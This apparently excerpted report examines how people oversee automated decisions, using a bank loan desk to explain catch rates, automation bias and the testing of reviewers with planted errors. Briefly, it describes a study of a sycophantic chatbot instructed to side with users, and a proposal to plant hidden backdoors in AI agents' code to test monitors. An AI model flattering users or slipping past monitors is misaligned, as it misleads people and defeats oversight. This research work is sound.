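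Respondents faulted the algorithm mainly for mistakes and secrecy. Perceptions of bias differed by only about three percentage points between the algorithm and the human decision-maker in each case, and when Treyger and colleagues asked respondents to compare the two directly, a slight majority thought AI was less biased than humans. People therefore seem to accept the part of the machine heuristic that treats machines as neutral, but doubt the part that treats them as exact. If so, a bank might hear from applicants who think the computer misread their income, but rarely from those who suspect discrimination.

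Differences in what people knew about the case probably explain part of the conflict with Choi and Chao. RAND's respondents read that the job applicant was a good fit and that the claimant was eligible, whereas Choi and Chao's participants had no independent way to tell whether the decision was right. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) show in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* how much seeing an error matters. They showed 179 people ten loan applicants, each with a forecast of whether the applicant would repay, and attributed identical forecasts to a "credit analyst" or a "statistical model". After each forecast, participants learned whether the applicant had actually repaid.

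Participants' ratings of the analyst and the model did not differ detectably before the first wrong forecast. Afterwards, they rated the model less accurate and less fair than the analyst, by about a third of a standard deviation or slightly more. The first error widened this gap further in a version where all the errors affected women who had in fact repaid, but not detectably when the errors affected both men and women.

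Real applicants rarely see errors this clearly. Someone whom the bank refuses cannot show that they would have repaid, or compare their file with other people's. Mok and colleagues' results suggest that people will punish a machine for a mistake they can see, but that does little to help applicants who cannot see one. Visible errors are not a complete explanation, since RAND found the larger gap for the job applicant, whose rejection was not clearly wrong. That assessment included a video interview, and people may doubt that an algorithm can judge friendliness. Yet Choung, Seberger and David (2023), in *When AI Is Perceived to Be Fairer than a Human*, also studied job applications and found that people perceived AI as fairer than a human.

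The reasons in a refusal letter could therefore greatly affect whether people object. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 Germans about decisions on refugees, daycare places and university admission. Participants rated automated decisions as less fair overall, but reasons specific to the person's case largely closed the gap. In lending, specific reasons can also help applicants challenge a refusal. An applicant who reads "your credit history is too short" can check that against the lending rule and find any error, whereas "our assessment was negative" gives them nothing to dispute. Specific reasons may therefore make some applicants more content with a refusal while giving others grounds for an appeal.

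Opinions also depend on what people have just been thinking about. In a 2026 experiment, over 11,000 people in eight European countries rated how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring, from AI and from human recruiters, in random order. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, people who considered AI first were more worried about human recruiters, while those who considered humans first were less worried about AI. Florian Stoeckel, who led the research, warns in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* that anyone promoting AI could stress human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair. If a bank presents its score as the solution to prejudiced officers, refused applicants may become less suspicious of the score, regardless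 of its quality.

### From belief to behaviour

Changing what people believe about a machine doesn't reliably change what they do, which makes all this evidence harder to use. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, using a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. The 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with it. They saw either no label above the chat or one of three labels. The first identified the chatbot as AI, the second also warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added to both that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

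The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Each of the two stronger labels slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity (by 0.11 standard deviations) and reduced trust. Neither label reliably reduced participants' belief that they were in the right or increased their willingness to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works through the feeling of being understood, which the labels left intact, or that people think a general warning applies to others.

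The contrast between belief and influence is less sharp than the title implies. The stronger labels lowered participants' belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as they lowered perceived objectivity, and the confidence intervals include effects of about 0.2. The labels may have had a small effect on both, but the safest reading is that they didn't change either much.

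The study also measured opinions and intentions, and participants didn't have to check an output against documents. It still gives a reason to test Link 2 separately. Bank officers trained about biased scores might say in a survey that they consider the system less objective, yet go on confirming its recommendations as before. Applicants could likewise read a warning about AI in the refusal letter, think a little less of the system and still not appeal.

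### What a low appeal rate can show

The number of appeals depends on how many refusals are wrong and on how many of the people affected object. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 applicants a month and, for simplicity, that only wrongly refused people appeal. In January 50 refusals are wrong and one in five of those applicants appeals, so the bank receives 10 appeals. By December 200 are wrong, but only one in twenty appeals, because the refusal letters now mention an automated assessment and give no specific reason. The bank again receives 10 appeals, although it is making four times as many errors.

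A low or steady appeal rate therefore does not show that an operator's decisions are right, that applicants consider them fair or that officers are checking the files. The rate also leaves out errors in the applicant's favour, because applicants do not appeal when they receive a loan they should have been refused.

Appeals are still worth reading one by one. If an independent check confirms that an appeal was justified, the bank has found a wrong refusal, and there are at least as many wrong refusals as confirmed appeals. Several justified appeals about short credit histories would justify examining every refusal on that ground. A low success rate is little evidence that the refusals were correct if the person deciding the appeals looks at the same score and defers to it.

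To estimate how many errors go unreported, the bank can take a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed and have someone who cannot see the recommendation check them against the lending rule. If the checker finds no errors in 300 files, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of unappealed refusals contain an error, provided that the checker would have noticed any errors in the sample.

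The bank can also measure how far its letters discourage appeals. It sends its current letter to a random half of refused applicants, and sends the other half a letter that gives the specific reason, quotes the relevant part of the lending rule and includes a reply form. With about 770 letters of each kind, the bank has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the appeal rate from 1 to 3 per cent. A second trial could keep the reasons constant and vary only whether the letter mentions the officer or the scoring system first, provided both versions are true. This would directly test whether people object less when they think a machine decided.

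Finally, the bank should ask some of the people who did not appeal why they didn't, because managers may guess their reasons wrong. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, in which recipients of social benefits were more sceptical of AI in benefit decisions than other people. Non-recipients overestimated the recipients' trust in AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

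## Measuring whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Appeals reveal only errors that loan officers failed to correct. To measure how many errors the officers do correct, the bank needs files for which it knows the right decision. Someone who cannot see the system's recommendation can determine that decision from the documents and the lending rule. The bank can't use repayment to judge which decisions were right, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

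Suppose the bank does this for 1,000 applications. Officers working alone get 200 of them wrong, and the system gets 100 wrong. When officers see the system's recommendations, they respond as follows.

| | System wrong | System right |
|---|---|---|
| Officer changes the recommendation | 55 | 45 |
| Officer keeps the recommendation | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The officers miss 45 of the system's errors and overturn 45 of its correct recommendations, so the officers and the system together get 90 applications wrong.

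### The basic rates

Four rates describe how a reviewer handles a machine's output:

- Catch rate = wrong outputs corrected ÷ all wrong outputs = 55 ÷ 100 = 55%
- False-override rate = correct outputs changed to wrong ones ÷ all correct outputs = 45 ÷ 900 = 5%
- Commission error rate = wrong outputs acted on ÷ all wrong outputs = 45 ÷ 100 = 45%
- Omission error rate = problems missed ÷ all problems the machine failed to flag

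When every output is a recommendation to grant or refuse, the commission error rate is 100 per cent minus the catch rate. Omission errors need a separate count. If 20 files contain forged payslips that the system did not flag, and officers overlook 12 of them, the omission error rate is 60 per cent. If officers with no flagging system would have overlooked 4 of the same 20, the missing flags account for only the other 8.

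The officers and the system together make fewer errors than either alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the machine fails, detecting its errors, and outperforming both the person alone and the machine alone. This desk achieves the third on total errors. Many evaluations would check nothing further. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers check only whether the joint outcome is better than the person's own.

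Yet the officers catch only 55 per cent of the system's errors. If officers working alone are as accurate on the 100 files the system got wrong as on the rest, they would have decided 80 of them correctly, so seeing the recommendation has led to 25 more errors. On the other 900 files, officers alone would have got 180 wrong and now get 45 wrong, so the recommendation has prevented 135 errors. Because this gain is larger than the loss, total accuracy rises, and the total alone does not reveal the 25 added errors.

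The bank has to check the figure of 80 by having officers judge the same 100 applications without the recommendations, because applications that confuse the system may also confuse people. If officers alone got only 60 right, the recommendations would have caused 5 additional wrong decisions instead of 25.

The system alone would make 100 errors, so adding the officers reduces the total by only 10. The earlier cost example put the expected harm at 12 euros per unreviewed recommendation and the cost of a review at 5 euros. With a catch rate of 55 per cent, a review seems to save 6.60 euros. But if a false override does as much harm as a missed error, the 45 false overrides reduce that saving by 5.40 euros, leaving 1.20 euros, which is less than the cost of the review.

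### What the agreement rate leaves out

Managers often know only the agreement rate, since the software can record it without anyone establishing the right decision. At this desk it is 90 per cent. It depends on three quantities:

agreement rate = 1 − eq − (1 − e)f

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, q the catch rate and f the false-override rate. A manager who knows that e is 10 per cent still has one equation with two unknowns. These three desks all agree with the system 900 times out of 1,000:

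| Desk | System errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The officers in the example | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| Reviewers who object only when the system is right | 0 | 100 | 200 |

Agreement is also a poor sign of influence. Officers who had never seen the recommendations would still match 740 of them, 720 because both were right and 20 because both were wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Eight reported the agreement rate, and eight reported the switch fraction, or how often people change their first decision after seeing the advice. Neither figure shows whether agreeing or switching was right.

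A test of automation bias has to include outputs known to be wrong and compare what reviewers do with what they would otherwise have done. Researchers make this comparison in three main ways.

### Taking the machine away

One way to measure whether reviewers catch a machine's errors is to give the same cases to people with and without the machine. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) established this design with a simulated flight task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

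Eighty students worked at a computer display. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

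Each student faced 100 events over eight trials, each lasting a little more than eight minutes. The aid gave the right instruction for 88 events and no instruction for six. For the other six, its instruction contradicted the gauges or the map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent). Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

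Over all 100 events, however, the aided students did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The loan desk likewise has a better total but a worse record where the machine fails. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, participants without automation outperformed the others, which is true of the unannounced events but not of the whole task.

With random assignment and large enough groups, this design can show that the machine changes the error rate. The 41 per cent is strong evidence because it can be compared with the 3 per cent. The 65 per cent has no such comparison because students without the aid had no instruction to follow. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, made this kind of comparison possible by counting how often medical students left out a safe medicine. They did so 7 per cent of the time without any alerts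 and 64 per cent when a false alert warned against it.

The design shows the machine's overall effect on a group, but not which individual decisions it changed or why people follow wrong outputs. Skitka's students followed wrong outputs even though they thought the aid was only about 82 per cent reliable. It was actually 94 per cent reliable, both at announcing events and at giving the right instruction. A survey of how far officers trust their system would therefore be a poor substitute for counting their errors.

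### Asking for a decision before the advice

Another approach is to have each officer record a decision before seeing the recommendation, then let the officer revise it. People made a first judgement this way in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Comparing the two decisions reveals individual reversals, including negative consultations, in which someone changes a correct first judgement to match a wrong output.

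Return to the 100 applications that the system gets wrong. Officers were right at first on 80 of them and end up right on 55. In the simplest case, they gave up 25 correct decisions and kept all 20 of their own errors. The rate is then:

negative consultation rate = negative consultations ÷ cases with a correct first judgement and a wrong output = 25 ÷ 80 = 31%

Subtracting this from 100 per cent gives 69 per cent, which researchers call relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) calculates it with the same denominator. On the other 900 files, the officers were wrong at first on 180 and accepted the system's correction on 135 of these, or 75 per cent. So they switched to the system's answer much more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which is a better sign than the switch fraction of 16 per cent.

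*Beyond AI advice* (2026) has a formula that combines these figures into the accuracy of the pair:

joint accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)(1 − n) + (1 − h)ms

Here h is the officers' accuracy alone, m is the machine's accuracy, n is the negative consultation rate and s is the share of mistaken first judgements that officers correct after seeing a correct output. With h = 0.8, m = 0.9, n = 0.3125 and s = 0.75, the three terms are 0.72, 0.055 and 0.135, which add up to 0.91. The formula assumes that officers are equally accurate whether the machine is right or wrong. Where that holds, the bank can use it to calculate how much it could gain from each kind of improvement. For example, ending all negative consultations would raise accuracy from 91 to 93.5 per cent.

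Published rates of negative consultation often use a different denominator. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reported an automation bias rate of 7 per cent among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with AI predictions. The rate is 38 negative consultations divided by all 560 assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was wrong. Calculated this way, the rate for the 25 negative consultations at the loan desk would be 2.5 per cent instead of 31. A rate of 7 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the experts resisted wrong advice 93 per cent of the time.

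Some reversals would have happened without advice. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25 per cent threshold, so an expert who said 26 per cent one day might say 24 two weeks later and be counted as having reversed. A group that repeated the task without AI would show how many reversals come from this inconsistency.

Showing the advice straight after the first judgement reduces that problem but creates another. By then, officers have already read the file and written down a decision, which they may not want to change. If they see the recommendation first in their normal work, the test measures a different and probably more careful way of working.

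### Changing only the label

Neither design shows whether officers defer to the machine because it is a machine or would follow any adviser who saves them work. To find out, the bank can give two groups of officers the same files and recommendations, telling one group that the recommendations came from the scoring system and the other that they came from an experienced colleague. The bank can do this without lying if it uses old files on which the system and a colleague made the same recommendation, including some on which both were wrong.

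If officers open fewer documents and catch fewer errors under the machine label, their beliefs about the source must be the reason. This comparison is the most direct test of Link 2, especially if the officers also rate how objective they think the adviser is. If catch rates are equal and the test was large enough to detect a difference, warnings about the limits of machines will probably do little for this desk. Mok and colleagues labelled identical repayment forecasts in this way, but they measured people's opinions of the forecasts, not how carefully people checked them.

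The label test can't show whether the system is worth having, because everyone in it gets advice. A bank deciding whether to keep the system needs to compare officers working with and without it. If it also wants to know which officers abandon good judgements, and on what kinds of file, it needs to record their decisions before and after they see the advice.

### Sensitivity and readiness to object

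A low catch rate can mean that officers cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones, or that they have doubts but let the recommendation stand. Training in how to read a bank statement might help with the first problem but not the second. Signal detection theory distinguishes between the two, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs.

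In signal detection theory, each file leaves the officer with some doubt about the recommendation. Doubt is usually greater when the recommendation is wrong, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average doubt about wrong recommendations and the average doubt about correct ones. The criterion (c) is the level of doubt at which the officer objects, measured from the midpoint between those averages, so an officer with a high criterion needs more doubt before objecting.

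Both come from the catch rate H and the false-override rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. For the loan desk, z(0.55) is 0.13, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.77 and a criterion of about 0.76.

Working alone, the same officers would have contradicted the system on 80 of its 100 errors and 180 of its 900 correct outputs, a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false-override rate of 20 per cent. Their sensitivity would be 1.68 and their criterion 0. Seeing the recommendation has hardly changed how well they distinguish errors from correct outputs, but it has made them much less willing to object.

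Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar split in an experiment with 290 people, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Their accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly from those of people without AI, but the recommendations led them to say the theme was present on less evidence. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias because a comparison of accuracy would miss it. The criterion in their task measures how readily people say the theme is present, not how readily they say the AI is wrong, so its values are not comparable with those of the loan desk.

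Telling officers to be more critical mainly lowers their criterion. If the loan officers reached a catch rate of 80 per cent this way, with their sensitivity still at 1.77, they would overturn about 159 correct recommendations, and total errors would rise from 90 to 179. To catch more errors without overturning more correct recommendations, they need higher sensitivity, which better documents or more time might provide.

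The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what they cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses a standard formula that can be written as:

β = (share of correct outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)

An officer should object when the level of doubt a file raises is at least β times as likely when the output is wrong as when it is correct. The matching criterion is the natural logarithm of β divided by d′. If missing an error costs the same as overriding a correct output, β is 9 for this desk and the best criterion is 1.24. Officers would then catch only 36 per cent of the system's errors, but they would override so few correct outputs that total errors would fall to 79. Their actual criterion of 0.76 is about right if missing an error costs 2.3 times as much as a false override. A target for the catch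 rate therefore makes little sense until the bank has decided what each mistake costs.

### Planting errors in live work

Officers in an experiment know that they are being studied. To see how they work on an ordinary day, the bank can hide planted errors among the real cases. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether reviewers detect wrong outputs. A checklist can confirm that an officer has been trained and has an override button, but the officer may still never use it.

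The best-known precedent is airport security, where software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who raises the alarm sees a message that the item was artificial, then examines the image again with the item removed. The software records hits and misses without anyone having to put a real weapon in a bag.

AI companies could test their own reviewers in a similar way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in the work of AI agents and measuring the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. It found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers.

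At the bank, a small team outside the lending desk would prepare the test files. The officers should know that some files contain planted errors and what the bank will do with the results, but not which files these are or when they will arrive. The files must look ordinary in every respect, including the case number, arrival time and layout. If one has a careless detail, such as an applicant whose address doesn't exist, everyone on the desk will soon learn to recognise a test.

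The errors should come from the system's real mistakes, which the bank knows from confirmed appeals and from rechecking old decisions. They might include a refusal based only on a short credit history, an approval with repayments at 41 per cent of income, and a forged payslip that the system did not flag. The test should also include cases where information is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deleted passages. People may not share this blind spot, but a test that contains only visible mistakes cannot show whether they do.

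Planted errors must not affect real people. The safest method is to copy an old application, change the identifying details and attach a wrong recommendation. The software holds all the reviewers' decisions for a few hours and removes the planted cases before any letter, payment or credit report goes out. If the removal program fails, all decisions should stay on hold. The bank must also keep planted cases out of its monthly totals and out of the data it uses to retrain the system, which would otherwise learn the planted errors.

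Officers learn from prompt feedback, as baggage screeners do, but they can also learn from it how often tests occur. A bank that mainly wants to measure how often officers catch errors can wait until the end of the month to go through the missed cases with them.

Bainbridge's objection that artificial failures destroy trust is stronger when real failures are rare. If the system gets 10 per cent of applications wrong, planting one error per 100 files raises the error rate officers see to about 11 per cent, a change they will hardly notice. If the system errs only once in 1,000 files, planting errors at the same rate makes errors about eleven times as common.

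### How many errors to plant

The number of planted errors n needed to estimate a catch rate p to within a margin m, with 95 per cent confidence, is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

Estimating a catch rate near 80 per cent with a margin of 10 points requires 62 planted errors, and a rate near 55 per cent requires 96. At one planted error per 100 files, 62 errors require 6,200 files, which may be a few weeks' work for a large desk and a year's for a small one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 55 per cent between two periods, the bank needs about 54 planted errors in each period, or about 108 in total.

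If officers catch all 30 planted errors, the bank can rule out only miss rates above about 10 per cent. A perfect score also makes z(H) infinite, so the bank cannot calculate the officers' sensitivity. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also applies, adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, so 30 out of 30 becomes 30.5 out of 31, or 98.4 per cent.

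These numbers measure the desk as a whole. If ten officers share 62 planted errors, each sees about six, and an officer whose true catch rate is 80 per cent has a one-in-ten chance of catching three or fewer, so individual scores are too uncertain to justify a bonus or a warning. When officers' catch rates differ greatly, the desk's margin of error is wider than the formula gives, and spreading the errors over many officers helps.

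The bank can find false overrides by rechecking the cases in which officers overrode the system. Planted errors can't reveal them, because every planted output is wrong. In the example, the bank would recheck only 100 of every 1,000 files and find that officers were right to override the system in 55 and wrong in 45. Dividing the 45 by the number of correct outputs in the 1,000 files gives the false-override rate.

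The same recheck helps to estimate how many real errors officers miss. If they caught 55 per cent of the planted errors and 55 real ones, the system probably made about 100 real errors, and the officers missed about 45 of them.

### How a test can flatter the desk

That last estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. Suppose the planted ones are easier and officers catch 80 per cent of them. The bank would divide the 55 real errors they caught by 0.8 and conclude that the system made 69 errors, of which the officers missed 14, when they actually missed 45. Easy errors are tempting to plant because everyone agrees they are errors, whereas a borderline breach of the lending rule can start an argument about whether the test was fair.

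Tests with too many errors can also overstate how well reviewers catch them in practice. In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and the formula for β suggests that this can be reasonable. Officers with a sensitivity of 1.77 who want to make as few mistakes as possible should catch about 66 per cent of errors when 30 per cent of outputs are wrong, 36 per cent when 10 per cent are wrong, and only 4 per cent when 1 per cent are wrong. Many experiments use high error rates to save time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one with radiologists in which 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, and cautions against applying that experiment's figures to practice. A bank whose system errs once in 100 files should expect a lower catch rate than a test with many errors suggests.

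Knowing about the test can also make officers more careful than usual. This helps if the bank plants errors all year, because the extra care becomes part of the normal work, but it is a problem if the bank tests only in one announced week before an audit. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that nobody has settled how often to run such tests, and mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions. After either change, an earlier catch rate may no longer hold.

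If the bank rewards officers for catching planted errors and ignores false overrides, they can earn the reward by objecting to everything that looks slightly odd. This will raise the catch rate but harm applicants with good files. Managers should therefore always see the catch rate and the false override rate together.

Some failures can't be planted, because the bank can only test for errors it has thought of, and drift may not produce a single wrong file to hide among the others. When people disagree about the right decision, as they often do about fairness, a planted "error" measures whether reviewers agree with whoever designed the test.

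The best safeguard against a test that overstates how many errors officers catch is to extend the blind recheck of unappealed refusals to a random sample of all files, with the officer's decision hidden as well. If the system errs 10 per cent of the time, 300 files will contain about 30 real errors, which is too few to measure the catch rate precisely but enough to reveal a large difference between the catch rates for planted and real errors. If officers catch 80 per cent of the planted errors but only half of the real ones, the planted errors are probably too easy, or the officers have learned to recognise them.

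## What tests of professionals have found

Researchers have tested teachers, clinicians, civil servants, bankers and military cadets with wrong or biased advice. Some of these tests show only that bad advice from a machine misleads people. A test of Link 2 also has to compare how people respond to the same mistake from a machine and from a person.

### Teachers correcting marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, compared how 1,339 teachers in Greece responded to a wrong mark attributed to either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers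 measured how far it was from the fair one.

With the harsh mark, the average gap was 1.39 points when the mark came from a colleague and 1.59 when it came from the AI, about 14 per cent larger. Adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics raised the difference to 0.30 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22 per cent. Goulas and colleagues report the 22 per cent as their main result.

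With the lenient mark, the gap was 1.94 points for the colleague and 1.82 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Nobody has tested whether the pattern carries over to lending. If it did, officers would let a machine's wrongful refusals stand more often than a colleague's, but they wouldn't do the same with wrongful approvals.

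The label's effect was small compared with the error that teachers left uncorrected under either label. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 was 3 points from the fair mark of 8, so the average gaps of 1.4 to 1.9 mean that about half of the error or more remained, even though the list of right answers made the fair mark easy to work out. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error was due to the suggested mark. Some teachers may have disagreed that four right answers out of five deserve an 8.

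### Thinking less of the machine and following it anyway

The teachers let more of the algorithm's harsh marks stand than the colleague's, even though they rated the algorithm lower on ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility. On scales from −5 to +5, the differences were around 2 points in the lenient version. On average, the teachers were also slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all.

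Goulas and colleagues attribute this mainly to perceived ability and responsibility. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect a particular belief explains. They estimated that perceived ability accounts for 0.22 of the 0.30 points and perceived responsibility for 0.14. These amounts overlap, so they can't be added together.

The paper describes the ability ratings in two incompatible ways, which is a problem for this explanation. According to one passage, teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions, but by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. According to another, the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability in the harsh version. The estimate of 0.22 is the label's effect on perceived ability multiplied by perceived ability's effect on the gap, so it is positive if both effects are positive or both are negative. If the AI label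 lowered perceived ability, then teachers who thought the grader more able must have corrected the mark more, and deference to a capable machine could not be the explanation.

The teachers also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so the ratings may be a result of the marking rather than its cause. A teacher who had just raised a 5 to an 8 might conclude that the grader was poor, while one who had kept the 5 would have a reason to think better of it.

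It may be possible to explain the puzzle without assuming that teachers think highly of the machine. Three out of four of the teachers' critical comments about AI grading concerned moral matters, such as a pupil's illness or family circumstances. A teacher can believe that a machine can't take these into account and still assume that it counts right answers properly. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness itself looks like a sign of competence. Teachers may also feel freer to correct colleagues because they have met some who mark too harshly.

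These findings do not establish that the machine's perceived objectivity caused the effect. The teachers' fairness ratings accounted for almost none of it, but the questions did not cover freedom from personal interest or emotion.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), a pilot study, found a similar gap between what clinicians thought of AI recommendations and what they did with them. The 68 participants, 59 of them nurses, each judged AI recommendations for 21 invented patients. The recommendations were wrong for 11 of the patients. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale, but accepted half of them. They also rejected 16 per cent of the correct ones.

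These two rates give a sensitivity of about 0.97 and a criterion of about 0.49. The clinicians could partly tell good advice from bad, but they leaned towards accepting advice. That was a poor strategy, because they lost as many points for accepting a wrong recommendation as for rejecting a correct one, and more than half the recommendations were wrong. The best criterion would have been slightly below zero. The clinicians learned after every case whether the AI had been right, so they had the information to work this out. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how many mistakes the clinicians would have made alone.

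### Clinicians given wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

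| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares results with good and bad advice, but not with no advice. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60 per cent of the images correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, and the other 20 points of the gap came from the help that correct suggestions gave. The wrong suggestions must still have influenced readers strongly, unless those 12 images were unusually difficult. Experience reduced this influence considerably, but even the most experienced readers rated more than half of those images incorrectly.

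A smaller study in the same review includes the missing comparison. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. These misses are omission errors, and the drop suggests that readers treated the absence of a prompt as evidence that there was no cancer. The sample was very small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

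Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, also found a difference by expertise. Clinicians reviewed children's records with a program that highlighted possible signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the program was wrong, trainees were never right, while clinicians who had finished their training were right 67 per cent of the time. But the study had only 21 participants. The published percentages imply that these figures come from four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians, so one more correct answer from a trainee would have raised the trainees' figure from 0 to 25 per cent.

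Training in the use of AI may not offer the same protection as clinical experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half the physicians, the suggestions in three cases contained serious errors, and this group reasoned less accurately. The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to such errors, but it can't show whether training reduces that vulnerability because it included no untrained physicians.

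Only one of the experiments in this review directly tests whether it matters that advice comes from a machine. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. This counts against Link 2, since the physicians seem to have trusted the advice rather than the machine.

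Clinicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In another trial, 50 physicians worked on difficult cases with or without GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Their median scores were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why the physicians benefited so little from the model. They may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

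Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. These experts also rarely gave up their own judgement for the AI's, switching to its side of the 25 per cent threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those assessments and gave up a right answer in the other 38.

These switches did slightly more harm than good when judged only by the threshold that determines whether a tissue sample is suitable for DNA sequencing. But the experts' estimates moved closer to the true share of tumour cells on average. Without a time limit, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. An AI can therefore improve estimates overall and still push some of them across the threshold. The same could happen at a bank with a fixed limit of 35 per cent of income.

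More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Average reliance was 0.51 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). It was 0.06 lower for each step up through four bands of experience, or about 0.18 lower for pathologists with over 15 years' experience than for those with under 5. The study did not test whether experience caused the difference.

### Civil servants choosing between a score and a report

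In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people to act as members of a Dutch school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. Half read that a learning algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that human consultants had produced it.

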